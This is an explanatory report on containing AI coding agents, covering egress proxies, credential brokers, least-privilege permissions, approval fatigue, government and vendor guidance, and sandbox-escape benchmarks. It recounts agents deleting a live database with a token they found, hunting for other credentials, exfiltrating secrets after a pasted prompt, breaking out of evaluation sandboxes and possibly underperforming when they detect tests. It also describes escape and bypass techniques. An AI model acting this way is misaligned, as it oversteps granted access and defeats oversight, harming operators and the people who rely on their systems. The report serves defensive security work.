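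Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's domain and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that session's virtual machine. The proxy also blocks requests that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from any other customer. Code that took over the machine's kernel might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy. The escape that Accomplish AI demonstrated in July began with a flaw in that kernel.

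According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), PromptArmor said that the same weakness became known in Claude Code in October 2025, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. PromptArmor also objected that Anthropic relied on users to keep sensitive files away from the agent, which was a weak safeguard for a product aimed at non-programmers.

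Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning it gives the agent every function reachable at that domain. Before approving a domain, an operator therefore needs to know what the agent could send to a stranger's account there. Many default lists are too broad to pass this test. Docker warns that its defaults include all of googleapis.com, which covers many Google services besides the AI ones. The default list for Claude Code's cloud service has more than 100 entries, including one for every address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers keep their own storage.

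Anthropic could apply its fix because it issues the tokens and runs the service. An operator allowing access to another company's service needs a rule that separates the operator's own account or project from everyone else's, such as GitHub's path entries or the repository limits in Claude Code's GitHub route. The proxy usually has to decrypt encrypted traffic to apply such a rule.

### Default settings for installing packages and browsing

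Current products make different choices about how much an agent can reach before anyone changes the settings.

| Product | Default network access for commands | Installing packages |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, on the user's computer | None | Needs approval |
| Codex, cloud | None once setup ends | During setup |
| Claude Code, on the user's computer | Sandbox is off; once on, its allowlist starts empty | With the sandbox on, needs an approved domain |
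| Claude Code, cloud | Allowlist | Common registries open |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Allowlist | Common registries open |
| Docker Sandboxes, on the user's computer | Allowlist | Registries on the allowlist |
| Vercel | Any public address | Any public registry |

The open defaults make installation easy but give the agent more places to send data. For an agent that works on private files, Codex's two-phase design or a mirror is safer than a long list of public sites. Claude Code has another option in auto mode when its sandbox is on. Claude names the hosts a command needs, a classifier reviews them together with the command, and the approved hosts stay open only while that command runs. This grants much less access than a permanent entry, but it relies on a classifier that misses some overeager actions.

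Browsing is harder to restrict because nobody can list in advance every site a research task will need. Many products give the agent a separate web tool so that its commands can stay offline. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to pages an attacker has just planted, although OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

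A live web tool can get around a sandbox's network limits. Claude Code's page-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox and follows its own permission rules, so the sandbox's allowlist does not restrict it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* reports that Cowork's web search and page fetching also bypass its egress controls. Cowork can also browse in the user's own Chrome, where the user may be logged in to many sites. The Alliance recommends turning web search off unless a task needs it. If a task needs both private files and the open web, an operator can split the work between two agents so that neither has access to both. The agent with the files should still treat the other's findings as untrusted text.

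Default settings also change, and existing users do not always get the new ones. According to Docker's documentation, an earlier version of Docker Sandboxes allowed all traffic except to blocked addresses, such as private networks. The current version blocks all traffic that its rules do not allow. Docker's cloud service now also blocks all destinations by default, but accounts created before that change still allow all of them.

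## Which files, credentials and permissions should an agent have?

An attacker who takes control of an agent gains little if the agent has nothing valuable to send or damage. Under least privilege, the operator starts with an empty sandbox and adds only the files, credentials and permissions that the job needs. But a coding agent on a developer's computer usually runs under the developer's account and can reach whatever the developer can, unless something restricts it. Excess access is common in other software too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

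### Folders and files

The operator chooses which host folders to *mount*, or make available inside the sandbox, and what the agent may do in each.

| Access to a folder | What the agent can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not mounted, or denied | Nothing | The task may need the files |
| Read-only | Read and copy files | The agent can send the contents out if it has a connection |
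| Read-only, with a private copy | Read the originals and edit the copy | The contents can leak, and the user may accept harmful edits |
| Read-write, no deletion | Add and edit files | The agent can overwrite a file with rubbish |
| Read-write | Add, edit, rename and delete files | The agent can destroy everything in the folder |

Claude Cowork offers the read-only mode and both read-write modes. Docker offers the private copy and can also start a sandbox with no host folder. Codex lets users set different rules within one folder. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a narrower rule overrides a broader one, so a user can let the agent edit a project but deny it access to the files there that contain passwords.

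As of May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands write only in the working folder but read almost the whole computer, except for certain denied folders. For tighter limits, a user can deny access to the home folder and then allow the project inside it. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. Claude Code merges those rules into the sandbox's settings, so denying a file in the permission rules blocks both the file tools and shell commands from accessing it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, so users should check that it is running.

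A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can bypass a limit on which folders an agent can access. If the software checks only the link's own location, a link in a permitted folder can lead to a forbidden file. Anthropic advises following the link first and then checking where it leads.

### Credentials

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent writes can read any credential in its environment. Keeping passwords in a secrets manager, a program that stores them securely, doesn't help if the operator copies them into the sandbox. OpenAI recommends using two keys for its own service. The application's main key, which can start sessions and call models, stays outside the sandbox. The sandbox gets a key that can only connect it to the service, so a thief could do little with it.

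For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a *credential broker*, a program outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to approved requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for the cloud version of Claude Code, which handles git, the tool that programmers use to record and share changes:

1. The agent's git program sends its request to the broker with a limited credential made for this purpose.
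2. The broker checks the credential and what the agent is trying to do, including whether it is pushing to the permitted branch of the project.
3. If the request passes, the broker attaches the real GitHub token and forwards it.

Code that takes over the sandbox can't steal the GitHub token or push to another branch, but it can still push bad code to the permitted branch. A broker stops an agent from copying a credential but lets the agent use it, so the checks in the second step matter as much as hiding the token. Docker's proxy, which runs outside the virtual machine, also adds keys to web requests.

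In Cowork's local design, each session's virtual machine receives a token with fewer permissions than the user's own. If something goes wrong, Anthropic can cancel that token without cancelling the user's.

### Anthropic's credential exercise

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts after a researcher tricked the employee into pasting a prompt. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked but is only weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general.

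The model's defences had little basis for blocking the instruction, because it came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Asking for approval would probably not have helped either, because the request would have gone to the employee the researcher had already fooled.

Either a limit on the credentials file or a limit on the outbound connection would alone have stopped the transfer, even if nobody had recognised the request as an attack.

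Anthropic has since given Claude Code's auto mode a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, even when the user asks, including sending secrets outside. This addresses the weakness that the exercise exposed, but a classifier can still miss an attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out in tests.

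### Narrow and short-lived tokens

Sometimes an agent needs a working credential, or finds one that somebody left behind. The damage it can do then depends on what the credential authorises (its *scope*) and how long it stays valid.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, a programming tool. According to a news article collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, when it hit a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and it found a file unrelated to its task that contained a token for doing so. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the deletion took nine seconds and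 caused a 30-hour outage.

Railway, the company hosting the database, received a valid token and carried out the agent's request, so the agent didn't have to defeat a sandbox. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of events. The token covered the customer's whole account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, or to a single environment within one, but its set-up process didn't make the choice clear. Its API also deleted volumes immediately, while deletions made on its website could be undone for 48 hours.

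Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour deletion delay to its API. It also delayed the deletion of backups, which had appeared to vanish with the database. For agents, it promotes a newer connection that uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk, and asks the user which projects to include.

Of these measures, a narrower scope would have helped most directly, because a token limited to staging could not have deleted the live database. An expiry date would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it, since even a one-hour token leaves plenty of time for a nine-second deletion. The 48-hour delay protects against a different mistake, in which an agent with the correct token deletes the wrong thing.

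Operators should expect agents to find stray credentials. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent got a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens without asking. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that the risk grows when keys never expire or several agents share them.

### Permissions for each task

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's permissions to what its current task requires. Companies usually assign access by role instead, so an accountant can open the accounts even on days when the work doesn't require it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides task-based permission into several decisions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool the agent picked, and which recipient,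 file or amount the agent may use with that tool. The operator must also decide how much of a tool's output the agent may read and how much authority it may pass to another agent.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) compared limiting an agent's permissions by role with limiting them by task, using 600 written requests from an invented company with six departments. An agent could hold up to 15 permissions, which Noyan weighted by how dangerous they were. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small language model to predict which permissions each request needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

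The tighter limits improved security but caused many tasks to fail. In the tests, this model withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of tasks, more than twice the 10% limit that Noyan had set in advance for practical use. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the system wrongly removed. An attacker who can alter the wording of a request may be able to get extra permissions granted. Per-task limits look promising on this evidence, but an operator would need a quick way to restore a missing permission.

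Agents can't be relied on to choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested this with simulated tasks that agents could complete with any of several tools, some more powerful than necessary. Across 544 scenarios, six of the 11 agents picked an overly powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models and added each tool's level of privilege to its description, which reduced these choices by as much as half. When the agents were also instructed to use the least privilege, the share of tasks completed safely rose, in the best case, from 18.8% to 51.1%, which still left nearly half without a safe result.

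Agents that assign permissions to others need the same limits. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The auto mode classifier blocked the change.

### Human approval

Many products ask the user before an agent does something risky. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes pairing approval with a sandbox, where the sandbox sets the technical limits and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask, for instance before acting outside those limits. Approval works as a permission control only if people read the requests.

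Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests in figures Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97% in figures it published in August. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

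An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. About a tenth of the commands got past both the testers and the classifier.

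The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Still, the fall in refusals over a session fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as the requests continue.

Many users turn off some or all permission requests. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets an agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

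In Anthropic's own internal use of Claude Code, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. This makes the tool less tiresome to use, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. Approving every action automatically would eliminate requests without preventing any harm. The safety benefit comes from the file and network limits on the commands that now run without a request. Users may also read the remaining requests more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure that either.

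Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The estimate that the classifier misses 17% of overeager actions is also rough, because it rests on only 52 examples. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

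Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible if approval requests are rare enough for people to read them. For the hundreds of ordinary commands in a long session, file and network limits are more dependable than a tired user's approval.

### Settings and files that cross the boundary

Even with well-chosen permissions, an agent can run a harmful command before the user has agreed to anything. A programming project can include settings for Claude Code, including *hooks*, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. Claude Code used to read these settings at start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who opened a stranger's project just to review it could therefore run the stranger's command. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this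 general kind. Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code read a project's settings only after the user accepts the trust request.

An agent can also affect things outside the sandbox after it has finished, through the files it leaves behind. In Docker Sandboxes, for example, this happens when the user's tools run files that the agent has edited in the shared project folder. Other coding tools have had the same weakness.

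*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven weaknesses in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of them, found in Cursor and Antigravity, the sandbox enforced its file limits, but a trusted program outside it then acted on what the agent had written. The other three involved gaps in a list of forbidden actions, a command that Codex treated as safe based on its name alone, and access to Docker's control socket. The companies have fixed five of the seven. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports but lowered their rating because it thought the flaws were hard to exploit. Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such flaws, but the fixes and published advisories support their findings.

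They recommend treating any project file that can start a program as sensitive and requiring approval before an agent changes one. The programs that read these files should run under the same limits as the agent where possible. Codex applies part of this advice by keeping its own settings folder read-only by default, even when the agent can edit the rest of the project. Git's usual list of changes leaves out git's own hooks, so someone reviewing the agent's changes can miss them. Docker tells users to check the hooks separately.

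Shared folders can carry the same problem from one sandbox to another. Docker Sandboxes can give several agents a shared store of *skills*, which are instructions and scripts for particular jobs. If one agent can write to the store, it can change what another agent later reads and runs.

### What an agent can learn by reading

AISI tested how much an agent could work out from readable files that contained no passwords. It placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and told it to find out how and why it was there. At first the agent could reach nothing outside the sandbox except the internal proxies that connected it to language models.

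AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute by name from its network settings and security certificates. It worked out an employee's full name from a username, and the cloud provider from hardware details. Its configuration files showed how the institute routed and authenticated requests to its models. One request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had customised, and the agent used these names to build an accurate timeline of the institute's research.

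AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. When AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses, the agent connected to services directly and found the institute's name in their certificates. AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the study shows what an agent can discover when it tries, but not how often one would look without being told to.

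Information an agent can read is a form of access because the agent can act on it. An agent that knows how a proxy works has a better idea of where to look for weaknesses. Many of AISI's tests need outside services, and an agent could include an employee's name or details of unpublished research in a request to one of them, by choice or because of a prompt injection. Least privilege therefore applies to the answers an agent receives as well as the files it can open. For example, an agent that needs one model does not need a list of a thousand.

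Laboratories face a further risk that an agent will recognise a test and behave differently, perhaps by deliberately doing badly to seem less capable. OpenClaw did conclude that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI points out that removing more information may not solve this, because an unusually empty environment is itself a sign of a test.

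## What do existing standards and guidance require?

Most published guidance on sandboxing AI agents is voluntary, and much of it leaves readers to judge how strong the sandbox should be. The main documents recommend the same basic precautions: giving an agent little access, blocking its network connections by default, keeping credentials out of its reach, and not relying on the model to restrain itself. They differ more over when a container is strong enough, and offer little help in measuring whether a particular sandbox is effective.

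### Who issues the guidance and whom it binds

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* has the widest official backing. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published it on 1 May 2026, with the Australian Signals Directorate as the lead name. It strongly recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access. A summary by one of the six, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reprinted in New Business, tells organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. It refers them to a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, for baseline requirements. The joint guidance also warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so an agent that stayed inside its sandbox during a trial might leave it in normal use.

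All of this is advice. By contrast, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has a container security standard with minimum measures that "must be implemented". But the standard covers containers in general and applies only to that department's systems and data.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, also publishes lists for AI. Its Top 10 for language-model applications includes "excessive agency" and unbounded consumption of resources, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026). A separate list for agents includes unexpected code execution and the abuse of identities and privileges. Prediction Guard, a software vendor, uses both of these risks to organise its advice on sandboxes. A company can use these lists to spot risks it has overlooked, but they are less useful for choosing between gVisor and a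 virtual machine because they don't classify defences.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

AISI published its sandboxing protocol in August 2025, together with the toolkit for its Inspect testing framework. The protocol is meant for people who evaluate AI agents. It rates isolation separately on three axes, and the toolkit's documentation sets out how to apply them:

- *Tooling* isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code at all.
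- *Host* isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host or compromising it.
- *Network* isolation controls which outside systems the model can interact with, including the internet.

Separate ratings make sense because evaluations need different combinations. A test of whether a model can answer questions from a set of documents may need no code execution. A test in which an agent attacks practice machines needs code execution and a network to attack, so evaluators must rely on strong host isolation and on keeping that network separate from the internet. The three break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations were failures of network isolation, not host isolation.

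Under the protocol, AISI expects the technical lead and the senior responsible owner, who is accountable for the risk, to use their judgement in choosing protections for each evaluation. Its general rule is that a more capable model or a higher-stakes test needs a more secure sandbox. When AISI published the toolkit, its main concern was that an agent might accidentally damage infrastructure. It was also running more tests that asked agents to escape, and researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes of their own accord.

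The toolkit has three plugins. Docker Compose runs a group of containers together and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, can simulate more complex environments and start or stop containers as demand changes. Proxmox runs virtual machines, and AISI recommends it for high-risk evaluations. Inspect also has a "local" option, which runs an agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation. AISI's *Sandboxes* says to use this only when the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox.

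Moving from Docker to Kubernetes increases the scale of a test but doesn't necessarily strengthen the sandbox boundary, because ordinary containers share the host's kernel in both. Kubernetes can run containers under gVisor instead, but an operator has to configure this. Anyone reviewing an evaluation therefore needs to know which container runtime and plugin it uses.

AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, keeps the same approach. It describes five parts of an evaluation system, including "Isolate", which covers matching containment to the risk of the work. The announcement, *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, mentions no change to the protocol. AISI plans to keep updating the Playbook as its methods develop.

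Several other evaluators have adopted AISI's sandbox plugins, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US standards agency NIST, and two non-profits, Apollo Research and METR. METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, turns a general rule about risk into a setting that researchers use every day. The setting has two levels, "standard" and "strict", and tasks in the same batch can use different ones. At the strict level, a researcher must separately switch on internet access, graphics processors, and any web search or page fetching that the model's provider runs. Restricting the provider's search and fetching closes a gap that some commercial products leave open. The allowlist must name each host exactly, although a researcher can also open the whole internet with a single entry. Model credentials stay outside the environment that the agent can touch. A trusted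 process calls the model, using a short-lived token instead of the provider's key.

### The British and Australian advice

The NCSC published more specific advice on agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim until formal guidance replaces it. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends a robust sandbox and access to only the resources that the task requires. It also recommends running the agent's code separately from both the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model. It advises organisations not to rely only on safeguards in the model or the agent software, because these can fail or attackers can bypass them.

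The NCSC's most useful addition is a pair of four-level scales, reported by DIGIT, for network access and computing. The network scale runs from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model hosted locally. The computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without isolation, to dedicated hardware kept apart from everything else. The NCSC advises denying network access by default and allowing only necessary connections. If an allowlist is too crude for a task that needs the internet, it suggests a proxy that can interpret the type of traffic and requires a person's approval for anything outside the agreed limits.

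An organisation can use these scales to describe its current position and decide what to improve. Many commercial agents cannot reach the top of the network scale because their models run on the provider's servers. The top of the computing scale is stricter than an ordinary virtual machine, which shares its hardware with anything else running on the host. The NCSC also warns that an agent might find and exploit a weakness in the controls around it, so a high position on either scale does not guarantee containment.

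Australia's guidance from November 2026 is about testing and not everyday use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* is for organisations that test agents' cyber abilities, especially when the agents can run code and reach networks, or when testers have turned off a model's safeguards. It tells them to:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
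- use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke;
- rehearse an emergency shutdown and make sure that operators can isolate systems;
- fix vulnerabilities, and change later tests in light of incidents and evaluation results.

The rehearsal is easy to neglect, but it is a sensible demand because an operator may need to cancel credentials and cut a network connection as well as stop the model in an emergency, and different people may control each of them. Like the NCSC, the Directorate also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

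### When guidance calls for a virtual machine

NIST's 2017 *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190) warns that a container doesn't provide as clear a security boundary as a virtual machine. It advises organisations to put containers on the same host only if they have a similar purpose, sensitivity and exposure to threats. Under that advice, an agent that runs unfamiliar code would be on a separate host from the company's customer database. The NIST guide is older than today's coding agents, but *Sandboxing & Isolation*, a community guide, still lists it as a reference.

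Other organisations reach similar conclusions. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, says in its guidance on embedded devices that people generally consider containers weaker than virtualisation. It leaves designers to weigh the risk against performance and notes that they can use both methods. Microsoft does not consider a shared kernel a sufficient boundary when hostile customers use the same machine. The payment card industry's container guidance is milder, asking organisations only to consider hypervisor-level isolation or a dedicated sandbox for high-risk work, as *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022) reports. An auditor could therefore let an organisation keep using ordinary containers if it had considered the alternatives.

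*Sandboxing & Isolation* offers a more practical rule. It sets a hardened, temporary container as the minimum and lists questions for the developer, such as whether the code can reach secrets or live systems, needs outbound connections, or can change stored data, and whether several customers share the machine. If the answer to several of the high-risk questions is yes, the guide recommends a microVM. A developer could answer the questions in a few minutes, but they cover only what is at stake, not how skilled the agent is at attacking its sandbox.

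NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents goes further and recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's by using a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine. It also recommends handling secrets through a separate mechanism so that the agent never receives them, and managing how long sandboxes last so that old code and secrets don't build up inside them.

NVIDIA also says a person should approve every action that would break the isolation rules, such as a network connection, and rejects the common option of approving something once and allowing it from then on. This prevents an early approval from covering a later, harmful request. But people may stop checking requests carefully if they get too many, so the rule is most likely to work if the sandbox already allows everything the agent normally needs and exceptions are rare.

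Even a virtual machine may be too weak for the most capable agents. In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits tested whether OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber could escape from one. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with strong cyber skills. Harmless-looking features, such as a display, give the agent more code to attack. Advice to use a virtual machine is therefore incomplete unless it includes removing the virtual devices that the task doesn't need.

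### Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators

Anthropic's practices are narrower than the government advice but more detailed. The company published them on 31 August 2026, after Claude models had broken into real systems from an outside partner's test environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

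The practices cover organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They apply in full when those organisations run cyber evaluations with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. They don't cover ordinary customers, whose models have safeguards that block prohibited cyber activity. Anthropic has asked every organisation the practices cover to commit to them, and says it follows them internally. No law requires this, but Anthropic decides who can test its unreleased models, so its request probably has more force than a government recommendation.

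By default, each evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model acts outside its permitted scope.

Evaluators should verify the sandbox configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. During this testing, a person supervises closely, the sandbox has no internet connection, and ideally the sandbox sits inside a second one. Evaluators tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic recommends testing at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and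 an unlikely escape could happen in one of them.

Having a model try to escape the sandbox is a much more direct test than checking a list of settings. But a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may have missed a flaw this time or not tried as hard as it could. The result also applies only to that model, so evaluators would have to repeat the test when a stronger one arrives.

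Evaluators must also confirm that each challenge is solvable. According to Anthropic, if the target is offline or the task is impossible, an agent will often look for another way to finish, which makes it more likely to go outside the scope of the test.

Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic wants instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. In the July incidents, Claude's prompts included a false claim that it had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to doubt whether the systems it found were real.

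Later research gives some support to this practice. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules, reduced how often the models reached outside by up to 96%. That figure is their best result, not a typical one, and both authors were writing for Anthropic. A clear instruction still takes so little effort that it is worthwhile, as long as evaluators heed the Australian warning against relying on prompts alone.

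Finally, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. It needs a description of the exercise's scope so that it can alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond it. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The practices are detailed but leave "hardened sandbox" vague. They don't specify whether a container is acceptable or which devices and system calls an evaluator should remove. Two organisations could both follow them and have sandboxes of very different strength, though the escape test should expose some of the weaker ones.

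### How the documents compare

| Guidance | Host isolation | Network | Credentials | Testing and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI protocol, August 2025 | Chosen for each evaluation; virtual machines for high risk | Chosen for each evaluation | Calls to the model stay outside the sandbox | Stronger sandbox for more capable models and higher stakes |
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Established security controls | No broad or unrestricted access | Avoid permanent and shared keys | Agents may behave differently in tests |
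| NCSC interim advice, August 2026 | Four levels, up to dedicated hardware | Denied by default; four levels | Only the access a task needs | Formal guidance will replace it |
| Anthropic's evaluator practices, August 2026 | Hardened sandbox | Only the model's service | Keys outside the sandbox | Check before every evaluation; model tries to escape |
| Australian testing guidance, November 2026 | Controlled test environment | Plan for misuse of access | Short-lived and easy to revoke | Rehearse shutdown; revise after incidents and results |
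| NVIDIA's coding-agent guidance | Separate kernel | Approval for each exception | Supplied without sharing them with the agent | Prevent build-up of code and secrets |

The documents agree most on networks and credentials and least on host isolation. An operator can check network and credential compliance fairly easily by trying a forbidden connection or searching the sandbox for keys. The documents also differ on what should trigger a review. AISI ties review to the model's capability and the stakes, Australia to incidents and evaluation results, and Anthropic to the start of each evaluation. An operator can use all of these triggers, since a new model, a new flaw or a mistaken setting alone can make a sandbox unsafe.

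### Can buyers tell a good sandbox from a bad one?

Whiteley (2026) complained in an October opinion article for TechRadar, *The AI escape is a red herring*, that "we can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one". *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* similarly says that people use the word "sandboxed" to mean different things.

Companies that sell sandboxes stand to gain from this complaint, because confused buyers may adopt the seller's criteria. Northflank, for example, publishes a buyer's checklist that calls for limited credentials, restricted network access, reliable deletion and escape testing. Most of this advice is sound, but the checklist then recommends Northflank's own sandboxes, which use microVMs or gVisor.

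But independent evidence supports the complaint. Rashidi, a computer scientist, reviewed 39 papers on the security of environments where agents run code. The researchers had tested isolation designs and permission systems against attackers, but had almost never compared them with one another on a shared benchmark. The escape tests by Marchand and colleagues don't fill this gap because they compare models, not products a company might buy. Andronchik and Lokhmakov came closer by comparing products, but they didn't include any attacks.

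Some features that vendors advertise, such as denylists, are also poor evidence of security. A denylist blocks particular commands and allows the rest, and many agent products use one. Rashidi cites a study that collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub and had a language model look for ways around them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass. None of the isolation papers in the review had retested its own defence against that kind of search.

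Public hacking contests provide evidence outside a vendor's control. At Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded tricks that only changed what the model said and attacks that needed the user to turn permissions off, so a winning entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. Such results show that a flaw exists, but not which product is safest, because contestants choose their targets and may spend more time on one than another.

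A common test would be most useful for host isolation, where testers could run the same attacks against every product and publish the versions and settings they used. A single overall score would be less useful. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* divides protection into seven layers and has scored 26 products, none of which covers all seven. It warns about a common setup that combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials. Such a setup could score well on resistance to escape and still let an agent send out a password. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also notes that a sandbox may have flaws, be misconfigured, or lack the fine-grained controls an agent needs.

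Until a shared test exists, buyers can ask for evidence on specific claims. AI Engineer suggests writing down what a sandbox should do and what would prove it:

- To show what can enter, the vendor provides the actual list of mounted folders and the identity of the program image.
- To show what can leave, it provides a record of exports and a test in which the sandbox refuses a forbidden connection.
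- To show that resource limits work, it runs code that tries to exceed them.
- To show whose authority the agent uses, it provides the access decision made by the service that the agent contacted.
- To show what remains afterwards, it provides evidence that it destroyed the sandbox and kept only the agreed files.

AI Engineer also asks what an attacker could reach if the isolation failed. A vendor can't answer this alone, because it depends on the buyer's network and on what else runs on the host. The buyer should also ask for the tests on the version and settings it will use, since some of the products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined were badly out of date or had weakened defaults.

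## How well can AI agents break out of sandboxes?

When told to escape, the most capable AI agents get out of badly configured containers almost every time and often get out of containers with known software flaws. In August 2026, an agent escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. These results come from capability evaluations, which don't measure how often a model would try to escape without being told to.

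The main public test of whether AI agents can escape containers is SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues released in March 2026 and later updated with newer models. Few similar benchmarks exist. Rashidi found only six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks, and some of those don't measure escape. RedCode, for example, tests whether an agent will run or write code already known to be risky.

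### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Each test runs a container inside a virtual machine that acts as the host. To pass, the model must submit the exact contents of a file in the virtual machine but outside the container. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers can measure real escapes without endangering their own systems.

The researchers deliberately planted a known weakness in each of the 18 tasks:

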